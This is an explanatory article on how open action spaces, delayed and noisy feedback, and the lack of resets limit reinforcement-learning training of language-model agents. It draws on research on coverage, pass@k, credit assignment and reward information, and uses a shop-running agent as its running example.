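# Pursuing goals in the real world and generating text: how open action spaces, slow feedback and irreversible outcomes limit what AI systems can be trained to do

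## What a learning system needs from its task

A machine learning system improves when a person or a program measures how good its outputs are and a training procedure changes the system's internal numbers to make better outputs more likely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to write this way, and later to prove theorems and produce working software. Developers now also use them as agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal, such as repairing a program or running a small business.

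Tasks differ greatly in how much corrective feedback they provide. Developers can score text, proofs and software quickly and cheaply, as many times as they like. A business takes months to show results, leaves the choice of actions wide open and can't be restarted from its opening day. Some researchers think this deeply limits training, while others expect skills learned on easily scored tasks to carry over to the rest.

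### Learning from existing text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it gives each possible next token a probability. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities, and they start out random. In *pretraining*, the long first stage, a training program goes through an enormous collection of text. At every position it compares the model's probabilities with the token that the writer actually used, and it shifts the parameters slightly so that this token becomes more probable. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity that pretraining maximises as a sum over all positions *i*:

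Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position *i*, *k* is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account, and Θ stands for the parameters. Suppose a text reads "the bakery opens at seven", and after the first four words the model gives "seven" a probability of 0.02. The natural logarithm of 0.02 is about −3.9. An update that lifts the probability to 0.2 brings the logarithm to about −1.6, and the sum rises.

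Nobody has to label text to train a model to predict the next token, because each token is the correct answer for the text before it. A trillion tokens therefore provide roughly a trillion training examples. Developers trained SmolLM3, an open model, on 11.2 trillion tokens. The model is corrected immediately, and a wrong guess doesn't carry over into later steps, because the training program feeds in the true token each time, whatever the model predicted. When people use the trained model, however, it continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes, as van Duijn and colleagues point out.

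### Learning from attempts

Existing text contains plenty of advice about shopkeeping, but not the right answer to what one particular shop should order next Tuesday. For tasks without ready answers, developers turn to *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The method is attractive because, as van Duijn and colleagues observe, judging an output is typically easier than creating one.

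For example, a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets two right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average score is 0.25. One common family of methods compares each attempt's score with that average. The two successes are 0.75 above it, so the method makes every token in them more probable, in proportion to that difference. The six failures are 0.25 below it, so the method makes their tokens less probable. If all eight attempts had failed, every difference would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. It also needs the attempts to vary, because a model that only repeats its current best approach never finds a better one.

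Chess illustrates the terms researchers use to describe these tasks. The *policy* is the rule that picks the next action from what the system has observed so far. In a chess program it picks the move, and in a language-model agent the policy is the trained model. The *action space* is the set of actions available at a given moment, such as the legal moves in a position. An *episode* is one complete attempt, such as a whole game, and its length is the *horizon*, measured in steps (forty moves) or elapsed time (two hours). An *outcome reward* is a score based only on the final result, which in chess is a win, draw or loss. A *checker* is a program or procedure that determines with little effort whether a result is right. The rules of chess provide one, and a test suite often provides one for software. A *reset* returns the environment to its starting state for another attempt, as when the pieces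 are set up again.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that for a model to practise a task, the environment must be resettable, efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one). Maths and code puzzles meet all three conditions. In his review of 2025, which Willison also quoted, Karpathy described reinforcement learning from automatically verifiable rewards as that year's major new training stage and said it taught models habits such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

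In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei argues that neural networks learn most where solutions are easy to check. He adds that the check should have low noise, meaning that the score should closely track the solution's real quality. As evidence, he notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because he also expects hard-to-verify benchmarks to be less popular, which leaves few cases that could test his rule.

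Both arguments are about direct practice. A model that can't practise a task may still do it well if it learned something useful from practising other tasks.

### Agents act by writing text

Gupta writes in *From Prediction to Action* that "models that predict are not the same as systems that act." A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as an email that orders 400 candles, so this distinction is not one between words and deeds. A program around the model, called a harness, gives it a text description of the situation, carries out the commands it writes, and returns the results as text. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) formally defines the action space as a subset of the model's possible text outputs, namely the tool calls and code that the environment can execute.

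The text adventure in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a simple example of the loop. The model writes "go south" one token at a time. The environment executes the command only once it is complete, then returns a new situation (the player stands in front of a garden), a reward, and a signal that tells the training program whether the episode is over. The last token of the command gets the whole reward.

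*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts training a chatbot to answer questions with training an agent to pursue a goal. When developers train a chatbot on people's preferences among answers, the episode ends after a single response, so the horizon is one step. An agent's episode has more than one step, and each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next. Gupta criticizes prediction on similar grounds, arguing that economically useful work rarely ends with one output from one input.

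The difficulty of training depends less on how many actions a task takes than on where the score comes from, how soon it comes and whether anyone can repeat the attempt. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps and alter dozens of files, but its developers can still restore the files, run the tests and start over within the hour.

"Pursuing a goal" also needs a definition, since the phrase invites speculation about what a machine really wants. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a definition based only on behaviour. Under this definition, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program that wins however its opponent replies does this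 within the game of chess. Soares makes no claim about inner feelings and treats wanting as a matter of degree.

By this standard, a system pursues a goal when it runs a business toward an end-of-year result, but not when it only writes the business plan, however good the plan. If a supplier goes bankrupt in March, the system has to find another, then raise a price or drop a product line to cover the cost, while still aiming for the same result. A plan written in January could not list the right response to every such event, so the policy has to choose again after each new observation.

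### Three tasks compared

Three tasks illustrate the differences. In the first, a model writes a product description for an online catalogue. In the second, it proves a lemma, a small auxiliary theorem, in a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Each proof attempt takes ten minutes, and checking it takes seconds. In the third, an agent receives $100,000 and has to make a shop profitable within a year. It makes about 50 important decisions a day, or about 18,000 in total, and is scored only on the final profit figure. Companies have had agents run real shops, though on varying terms.

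| | Product description | Lemma | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of action | Any short text | Any sequence of formal proof steps | Any purchase, price, message, contract or hire |
| Source of the score | A reader or a grading program | The proof assistant | The accounts |
| Feedback delay | Seconds to minutes | Ten minutes to write, seconds to check | Up to a year |
| Reversibility | Discard the draft | Start again from the same statement | Spent money and lost customers stay lost |

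A single copy of the model, working without a break, could make about 50,000 attempts at lemmas in the time the shop takes to produce one profit figure. Averaging many attempts also turns pass-or-fail results into a graded measure, as Wei recommends. A developer who runs a hundred attempts can tell a model that succeeds three times from one that succeeds thirty times. The shop produces only one figure in that time, so there is nothing to average. That figure is also a noisy measure of the decisions behind it, because it depends on the weather, the neighbourhood and the state of the economy.

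Writing a product description is less clearly an easy task than the table suggests. A proof assistant can verify that a proof is valid, but no program can verify that a description is good, so someone has to give an opinion. If the merchant scores the description by sales instead of readers' opinions, the task stays the same, but the feedback takes weeks to arrive and is quite noisy.

The shop's daily takings arrive much sooner than its profit figure, so a sensible agent would use them as feedback. But they are an unreliable guide to profit, because a steep discount can raise today's takings and reduce the year's profit. Working out which of the 18,000 decisions produced the final result is called *credit assignment*.

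### The obstacles that engineers listed in 2019

Engineers ran into most of these difficulties before language models became agents. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) named nine obstacles that kept reinforcement learning from working as well on real systems as in simulations. They were thinking of drones, data-centre cooling and recommender systems, and much of the present analysis of slow and unrepeatable tasks derives from their list.

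The list includes large state and action spaces, where a state is the situation in which the system acts. The number of actions can be a misleading measure of difficulty. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues judged millions of related actions much easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones, because a system has to sample each unrelated action separately to learn its effect. Two other items on the list, both of which apply to a shop, make a task open in other ways. First, real systems are only partly observable. No sensor measures the wear in a motor or the mood of a customer, so the effect of an action remains uncertain. Second, reward functions are often vague or combine several aims, and owners tend to discover what else they cared about after the system has improved the one number they gave it.

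Feedback can be delayed because sensor readings, the execution of actions or rewards come late. The need to act in real time makes this worse, since nobody can speed up a real building or shop to collect more data. Samples are limited partly because of delay and partly because of irreversibility. On some systems a single step takes between an hour and several months, and in online advertising or drug therapy the reward may come months later. Often there is no separate copy of the system for training, so every experiment runs on the real one and someone bears the consequences.

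Safety constraints also fall under irreversibility, because almost all physical systems can damage themselves or their surroundings. The entry on training from the logs of an earlier controller describes a way to partly avoid this problem, since the new policy learns from what the old one did before it controls the system itself. Only the operators' wish for explanations doesn't clearly fit any of the three differences.

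In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built simulated tests for all of the nine challenges except explainability. They trained two learning algorithms to control simulated bodies, from a pole balancing on a cart to a walking humanoid. Performance fell as they increased the delay in actions or observations, up to 20 time steps. Delayed rewards did less harm on the simpler bodies, where performance dropped markedly only once the delay reached about 100 steps, but the humanoid's performance fell off quickly. The number of action dimensions was a poor guide to difficulty. A four-legged body with 12 learned to walk in fewer episodes than a two-legged one with 6, because it was more stable to begin with.

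The mild effect of late rewards is weak evidence about the shop, because each algorithm had 30,000 episodes to connect a late reward with the action that produced it. Neither version of the list includes the lack of a reset as a separate obstacle, and the 2020 tests assumed resets were available, since the simulator started a new episode each time the last one ended.

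## Goals with a searchable set of moves and goals open to any action

A chess player who wants to win can list every legal move, but a shopkeeper who wants a profitable year can't list everything she might do. She could change her prices, opening hours or supplier, but she could also lend the back room to a knitting club or persuade the council to move a bus stop.

A task has a *legible search space* if a program can list or generate the possible moves, each move has a known effect, and a checker can score the result. An *open goal* is one that any action in the world might help achieve, with no list of moves and no easy way to score the result. These are working definitions rather than established terms, and many tasks fall between the two.

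### From chess to the shop

| | Possible moves | Effects of a move | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 35 legal moves a turn | Fixed by the rules | Exact |
| Go | About 250 legal moves a turn | Fixed by the rules | Exact |
| Formal proof | Unlimited, but a program can generate them | Computed by the proof assistant | Exact |
| Code with tests | Any program text | Mostly visible on running the code | Covers only what the tests cover |
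| Web errand | Whatever the page offers | Usually as labelled, with surprises | Often possible, sometimes partial |
| Shop | No complete list | Uncertain | Late and noisy |

Chess and Go meet all three conditions. The opponent's reply is uncertain, but the rules allow only a limited set of replies, so a program can play out the possibilities in advance. Formal proof also meets the conditions, even though the number of possible moves is unlimited because a proof may introduce any auxiliary statement. After each step, the proof assistant still computes exactly what remains to be proved.

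The check on whether the goal has been met is the first thing to become less reliable. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write, so a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. Next, the effects of actions become harder to predict. When an agent books a train ticket, the buttons it clicks usually do what their labels suggest, but the site may have changed overnight, and another passenger may take the last seat between two clicks.

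The last and less obvious problem is finding useful moves. A language-model agent in a shop can write any instruction, so it never runs out of things to try, but it has no procedure that is sure to produce the useful ones. On a website, it can read its options off the page, but nothing in the shop would point it to an option that involves the bus stop.

### Why counting options misleads

A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, while a Go player chooses from about 250 moves each turn. By the number of options alone, writing a paragraph is harder than playing Go. A 150-move game with 250 options per move could unfold in about 10³⁶⁰ ways, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token strings.

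Language models write sensible paragraphs on the first try because pretraining has put most of the probability on sensible continuations. After "the bakery opens at", a handful of tokens such as "seven" and "nine" share most of the probability, and almost all other tokens hardly ever appear.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compare reinforcement learning in Go and in language models. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with no knowledge of good play. A language model that started from scratch would almost never produce an answer that earned a reward, so it depends on pretraining to make the search possible. Yue and colleagues also think that pretraining limits the search. Answers far from what the model would normally write are mostly nonsense and score badly, so training keeps pushing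 the model back towards what it already did.

What matters, then, is how much probability the policy gives to actions that work. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with a *coverage coefficient*:

C = max over *x* and *y* of π\*(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* a response, π_ref the pretrained model, and π\* the best policy under a penalty for moving away from that model. If the best policy gives a certain response half the time and the pretrained model gives it once in 10,000 tries, the ratio is 5,000. Informally, C is the number of responses that must be drawn from the pretrained model to get a good one.

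Foster and colleagues prove that, in a simplified mathematical setting, the number of samples any algorithm must draw grows with C, up to a ceiling that depends on the strength of the penalty. The number of responses that need scores doesn't have to grow in the same way, because an algorithm can choose which ones get scored. This is encouraging for tasks where scores are hard to obtain. But the algorithm can choose only from responses the model has produced, and a model with poor coverage rarely produces good ones.

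### Waiting for a first success

Since a model learns nothing from a batch of attempts that all fail, training depends on how often a batch contains a success. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a batch of 16 contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

The chance that a batch contains at least one success is about 81% when *p* is 10%, 15% when *p* is 1%, and 1.6% when *p* is 0.1%. At 0.1%, about 98 batches in 100 are wasted, and the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average. That is about a week if each one is a ten-minute attempt at a proof, or a thousand years if each one is a year of running a shop.

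The probability *p* depends on both the task and the policy. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle in which ten branches, each ten nodes long, run outwards from a central point, and the model has to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. A program that followed a branch at random would be right one time in ten, but the small language model in the experiment, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced no correct path during training.

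The model therefore learned nothing from ordinary reinforcement learning. Three methods designed for rare rewards also failed. One estimated the value of intermediate steps, another rewarded progress and the third encouraged more varied attempts. All four methods worked on a puzzle with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

Prakash and Buvanesh solved the difficulty by mixing the large puzzles with an equal number that had five branches of five nodes. With the same algorithm and pass-or-fail reward, the model learned the smaller puzzles and then the larger ones. Other easy puzzles didn't help. When the easy ones had two branches, the model learned to explore only two before answering. When they had five very short branches, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections without searching. The easier puzzles had to require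 the same skill as the large ones. A developer can arrange that for a puzzle with two adjustable numbers, but it's much less clear what the right easier version of a shop would be.

### Acting from inside the world

Low coverage can stall training even in a closed puzzle. Open goals bring further difficulties, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey as unsolved problems in the theory of rational action. They contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He observes it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind. His decision fits a standard formula:

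arg max f(*a*), over all *a* in *Actions*

Alexei goes through a given set of actions and picks the one with the highest score f(*a*). Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no game controller, she is smaller than her world, and others in that world can think about her.

The formula requires the set *Actions* to be given in advance. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, including some that its earlier self could not have planned for. Moving the bus stop isn't in the shopkeeper's set until she thinks of it. If she never does, she can't learn from the scores that anything was missing, because they cover only the actions that somebody tried.

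Emmy doesn't have a stable function f either, because other people react to the kind of agent she is. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a job as a security guard who occasionally acts at random as an experiment. He might profit from a single theft, because nobody could have predicted it. But if he stole habitually, a perceptive interviewer would notice and he wouldn't get the job, so the result of the single theft would mislead him about a policy of stealing. In a milder case, a shop's surprise discount may bring in extra customers, but a discount every Friday teaches the regulars to wait for Friday. Reinforcement learning relies on such experiments, so a correct observation can lead it to the wrong policy.

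The third difficulty is that the world is larger than any model of it. Many mathematical guarantees about learning assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Emmy can't meet this assumption because she can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about a world that contains her. Demski and Garrabrant note that without it, her beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and she may fail to identify what causes what. For example, if roadworks divert people past a shop, an agent that runs the shop and has never considered roadworks might attribute the extra passers-by to its new window display.

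These are gaps in theory, and the survey doesn't measure how much harm they do in practice. It notes that people easily make choices that its formal agents can get wrong, such as taking ten dollars over five. Human shopkeepers are also part of the world they act on, and many make a profit. The argument means success isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that success is unlikely.

However, a shopkeeper does most of the job through language, including ordering, hiring, complaining and negotiating, so a language model has an interface to most of it. People have also written a great deal about these activities. A pretrained model therefore gives some probability to a vast range of useful actions, including odd ones, and may well suggest the bus stop when asked how to bring more people past the door.

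An agent can also shorten the search by stating a strategy in words before it acts. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot and colleagues have agents do this, and they vary the strategies instead of the individual actions. Ten different strategies are more likely to lead to different results than ten random variations in where to click, which may all end on the same page. The agent also reflects on how earlier strategies turned out before it proposes new ones. Across tests that included operating user interfaces, calling software tools and writing code, the method beat other ways of encouraging exploration, and agents learned tasks that had been too difficult for the starting model.

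The strength of the reply depends on what the training text contains. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue mathematically that predicting the next token tends to produce a model with good coverage, which they show is exactly what a developer needs to draw many responses and keep the best. But they assume that the text contains good responses to the task with reasonable frequency, and they see little hope otherwise. General advice on running a shop easily meets this condition. The rent a particular landlord will accept isn't in any text, although an agent can ask him. The reply is therefore stronger for knowing what kinds of action exist than for knowing which one suits a particular shop in a given week.

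### Does reinforcement learning find new strategies?

If pretraining supplies most of the actions, it matters whether trial and error can add any that the pretrained model would hardly ever sample. Researchers have disputed this since 2025, mostly using a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, and pass@256 roughly indicates which problems it can solve at all. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@256 unchanged, it has only made existing solutions more frequent, which researchers call sharpening.

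Yue and colleagues found sharpening and some narrowing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition-level maths problems. After 450 steps, pass@1 on those problems had risen from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 had fallen from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 problems that the model hadn't practised, pass@256 fell further, from 69.1% to 63.9%. Another trained model could solve 19 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, all of them among the 23 that its untrained version could solve. However, training a small model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions raised its results at every *k*, so small models had room to learn more.

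*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training a newer 14-billion-parameter model, describes the same pattern. The trained model was 2.1 percentage points better with one attempt, but the untrained model solved more problems when each had 64 attempts.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and on this measure training helped at every *k*. Yue and colleagues had already checked for this problem by reading the untrained model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems from a school-level maths set and for five of six from AIME 2024. The pattern also appeared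 in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses probably inflate the untrained model's results on competition maths, but they can't account for all of them.

A later paper, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), examined what these gains consist of by comparing 20 published models with the versions they started from, which could already reason at length. Under a tight length limit, much of the improvement came from finishing the answer in time. With more room, most of it came from being right more often on problems the starting model could already finish. On each of four sets of physics and maths problems, at most 2.1 percentage points came from problems that only the trained model could solve, after subtracting those that only the starting model could solve. A problem counted as new if the starting model failed it eight times, which is a lenient test.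 Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5% held up under repeated sampling or a reading of the solutions.

Sharpening changes some of a model's choices, not just its confidence in them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had an untrained model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. When they kept the trained model's opening word but used the untrained model's first choices at the later positions, the score reached only 14.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from the few decisions that training had changed. The mixed system also solved more problems than the trained model when each had 256 attempts, 67.5% against 61.4%, so the loss of variety may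 be avoidable.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for discovery. The researchers adapted an old computer game about sorting robots into programming puzzles, with a syntax that no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward failed, as expected from the batch arithmetic. They then rewarded the model for the fraction of test cases that each program passed, which raised the rate of complete solutions slightly above zero, and switched back to pass or fail. The rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

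The long wait makes sense given the number of attempts. Each training step normally used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts, so even a 0.5% success rate would give about four successes per step to learn from. In separate tests on simulations of bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

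The two sides may partly be describing the same process at different scales. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves small steps the model can already do sometimes, which makes it possible to combine them into complex solutions. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds on about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds on about 35%. The model can now solve in about three attempts a problem that almost every batch of attempts would have missed, even though training only made each step more reliable.

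Agents that use tools might gain more from reinforcement learning than models that solve maths problems, because each action can bring in information that the next one depends on. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent has to find the director before it can search for the nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 questions and the untrained agent solved 77. They differed on six questions, of which the trained agent solved five. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five, so this is weak evidence. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation. An agent trained to copy expert searches on the same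 200 training questions solved 73. It differed from the reinforcement learning agent on ten questions, and the reinforcement learning agent solved nine of them.

*KARL* (2026) reports a more impressive-looking result for agents that search for information. The trained model's best result in two attempts exceeded the untrained model's best in sixteen, and one attempt by the trained model matched eight by the untrained one. But if one trained attempt matches eight untrained attempts on every problem, two will match sixteen, so this comparison can't separate discovery from sharpening. The trained model also solved problems on which the untrained model had failed, which *KARL* treats as direct evidence of new ability. The untrained model may have been able to solve them too, since a model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all sixteen attempts 72% of the time.

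Even real gains in the range of problems a model can solve may not last. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that on two sets of problems, a model could solve more partway through training than at the start, and fewer by the end. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies a basic reason why new abilities are rare under the standard method: every attempt fails on the problems that most need new reasoning. It proposes training on a sequence of problems of suitable difficulty, much like the smaller puzzles that worked for Prakash and Buvanesh.

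Such remedies still use many attempts. Sun and colleagues' model made 768 attempts per step, or about 350,000 in the 450 steps before its sudden improvement, and a program scored each one against test cases.

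## What one final result can teach about the steps before it

A failed test shows that a program contains a mistake, but often not which line caused it. A shop's yearly loss is even harder to trace, because it follows about 18,000 decisions. Even when the final result is known and undisputed, the training method still has to determine which of those decisions to encourage.

### The policy-gradient update

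Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a *policy gradient*, a rule for adjusting the parameters so that the average score rises. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters and J(θ) for its average score. At step *t*, sₜ is what the agent has observed so far, aₜ is the action it took, and π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave that action. ∇ is the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The *advantage*, Aₜ, is how much better the action was than expected, and E is an average over attempts by the current model. Each update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

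In the simplest version, every action's advantage is the final score of the whole attempt. This works on average because helpful actions turn up more often in attempts that score well. But if all the scores are positive, the program raises the probability of every action it tries, good or bad, and only the differences in the size of these pushes help distinguish good actions from bad ones. Subtracting a typical score from each one removes much of this noise. The subtraction doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so an equal push on all of them cancels out.

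*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common method for language models, uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same task as the typical score. Attempt *i* gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its score, μ is the group's mean score, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. In the earlier example, where two of eight attempts succeeded, σ is about 0.43, so the differences of 0.75 and −0.25 become +1.73 and −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets +2.65, so dividing by σ makes a rarer success count for more. GRPO then applies Aᵢ to every token in the attempt, from the first to the last.

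An older approach trains a second model, called a *critic*, to predict the final score from each intermediate point, so that training can treat the steps differently. Tan and colleagues explain that a critic about as large as the language model takes up a lot of memory and makes training less stable, so GRPO doesn't use one.

### A good decision in a losing year

Suppose agents run four identical shops for a year. Two make profits of $30,000 and $10,000, and two lose $10,000 and $50,000. The mean is a loss of $5,000, the standard deviation is about $30,000, and the advantages are +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52.

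In the worst shop, the agent switched in March to a supplier that saved it $4,000 over the rest of the year. In October it bought far too much Christmas stock. GRPO gives both decisions an advantage of −1.52, so it makes the switch less likely, although the shop would have lost $54,000 if the agent hadn't switched. If the agent in the best shop wasted money on a radio advert, GRPO makes that decision more likely.

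Repetition corrects these errors, but slowly. If switching is unrelated to the other differences between shops, the shops that switch end the year $4,000 better off on average. Since profits vary by about $30,000 from shop to shop, it takes about 450 shops that switched and 450 that didn't for the difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking an effect seriously.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured how often this happens in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and looked at actions it took in exactly the same situation in different attempts. At the peak, over 40% of these actions had a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another. The opposing updates cancelled out,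 leaving less than 20% of the learning signal. The trained model succeeded on 76.7% of short tasks and 53.5% of long ones, although longer tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

If the shop's 18,000 decisions contributed equally and independently to the year's profit, each would account for 1/18,000 of the variance in profit. The correlation between any one decision and profit would be the square root of that, about 0.0075. Distinguishing such a correlation from zero by the same standard would take about 72,000 shop-years of data, though the same data could be used to test every decision.

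Signing the lease matters far more than one Tuesday's order, and many decisions are not independent because they follow the same habit. If the agent had 50 standing rules, such as how much to reorder when a shelf is half empty, and each contributed equally, a rule would account for 1/50 of the variance and about 200 shop-years would be enough. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns against scaling the noise by the horizon alone, because the noise in the update also depends on how the effects of different actions vary together, which score the method subtracts, and how the attempts differ. The survey also describes an "echo trap", in which scarce feedback can lead agents to settle into repetitive, safe behaviour, but it treats this as a single study's finding, not a general law.

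### How much information a result carries

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a score can teach. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, 0.47 when it is 10%, and 0.08 when it is 1%. At 1%, a success is worth 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and a failure reveals almost nothing because it was expected anyway.

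In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining. Picking one token from a typical vocabulary takes at most about 16 bits. Once pretraining is well under way, the next token is fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that it supplies about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model may write a very long answer before it gets any score. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on a competition maths problem, so a pass-or-fail score gave it less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt runs to a million tokens. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between a thousand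 and a million.

The shop would yield less information per token, because a year would take 18 million tokens if its agent wrote 1,000 for each decision. The profit figure could carry more than the one bit in a pass-or-fail result, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a graded score, and profit is a noisy score.

Ord also acknowledges weaknesses in his argument. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is barely relevant to any task.

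He therefore had to explain why reinforcement learning had done so well. His best guess was that the shortage of information limits how many things a model learns rather than how well it learns them. Reinforcement learning can make a model superb at the tasks it practises, but pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind. As evidence he cited DeepMind's Atari agents, for which training on one game usually interfered with learning another. He predicted that models would develop fewer unplanned abilities as more of their training came from reinforcement learning. If so, practice at software and maths would do little to help a shop agent deal with suppliers and customers.

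### Why a few bits can be enough

Later experiments support Ord's count of the bits but weaken the pessimistic conclusion. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a model with 8 billion parameters practised about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the whole run supplied at most about 320,000 bits. Freezing the model and training a small add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as ordinary training, which adjusts every parameter. The researchers had expected this from the bit count. The model needed very little information to get better at maths.

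*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the add-on to 13 adjustable numbers, which take up 26 bytes. On school-level word problems, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%. Part of the 15-point gain may come from how the researchers ran the test, since the same untrained model scored 88.2% in another set-up in the paper. But the result doesn't depend on that test alone, since across six sets of maths problems, training 196 numbers produced 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

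Morris and colleagues suggest a reason. A model that imitates a worked solution has to fit every token, including phrasing that doesn't affect the answer. When a model learns from rewards instead, irrelevant phrases appear in both successes and failures, so their effects cancel out over many attempts, while the effects of useful steps build up.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, builds on this to answer Ord directly. It argues that pretraining provides a huge number of bits about predicting text, most of which are noise for any particular task, while the few bits in a reward all concern the task. If the number of bits were what mattered, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts should easily beat reinforcement learning, because it provides a signal on every token, but according to the essay it works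 less well in practice.

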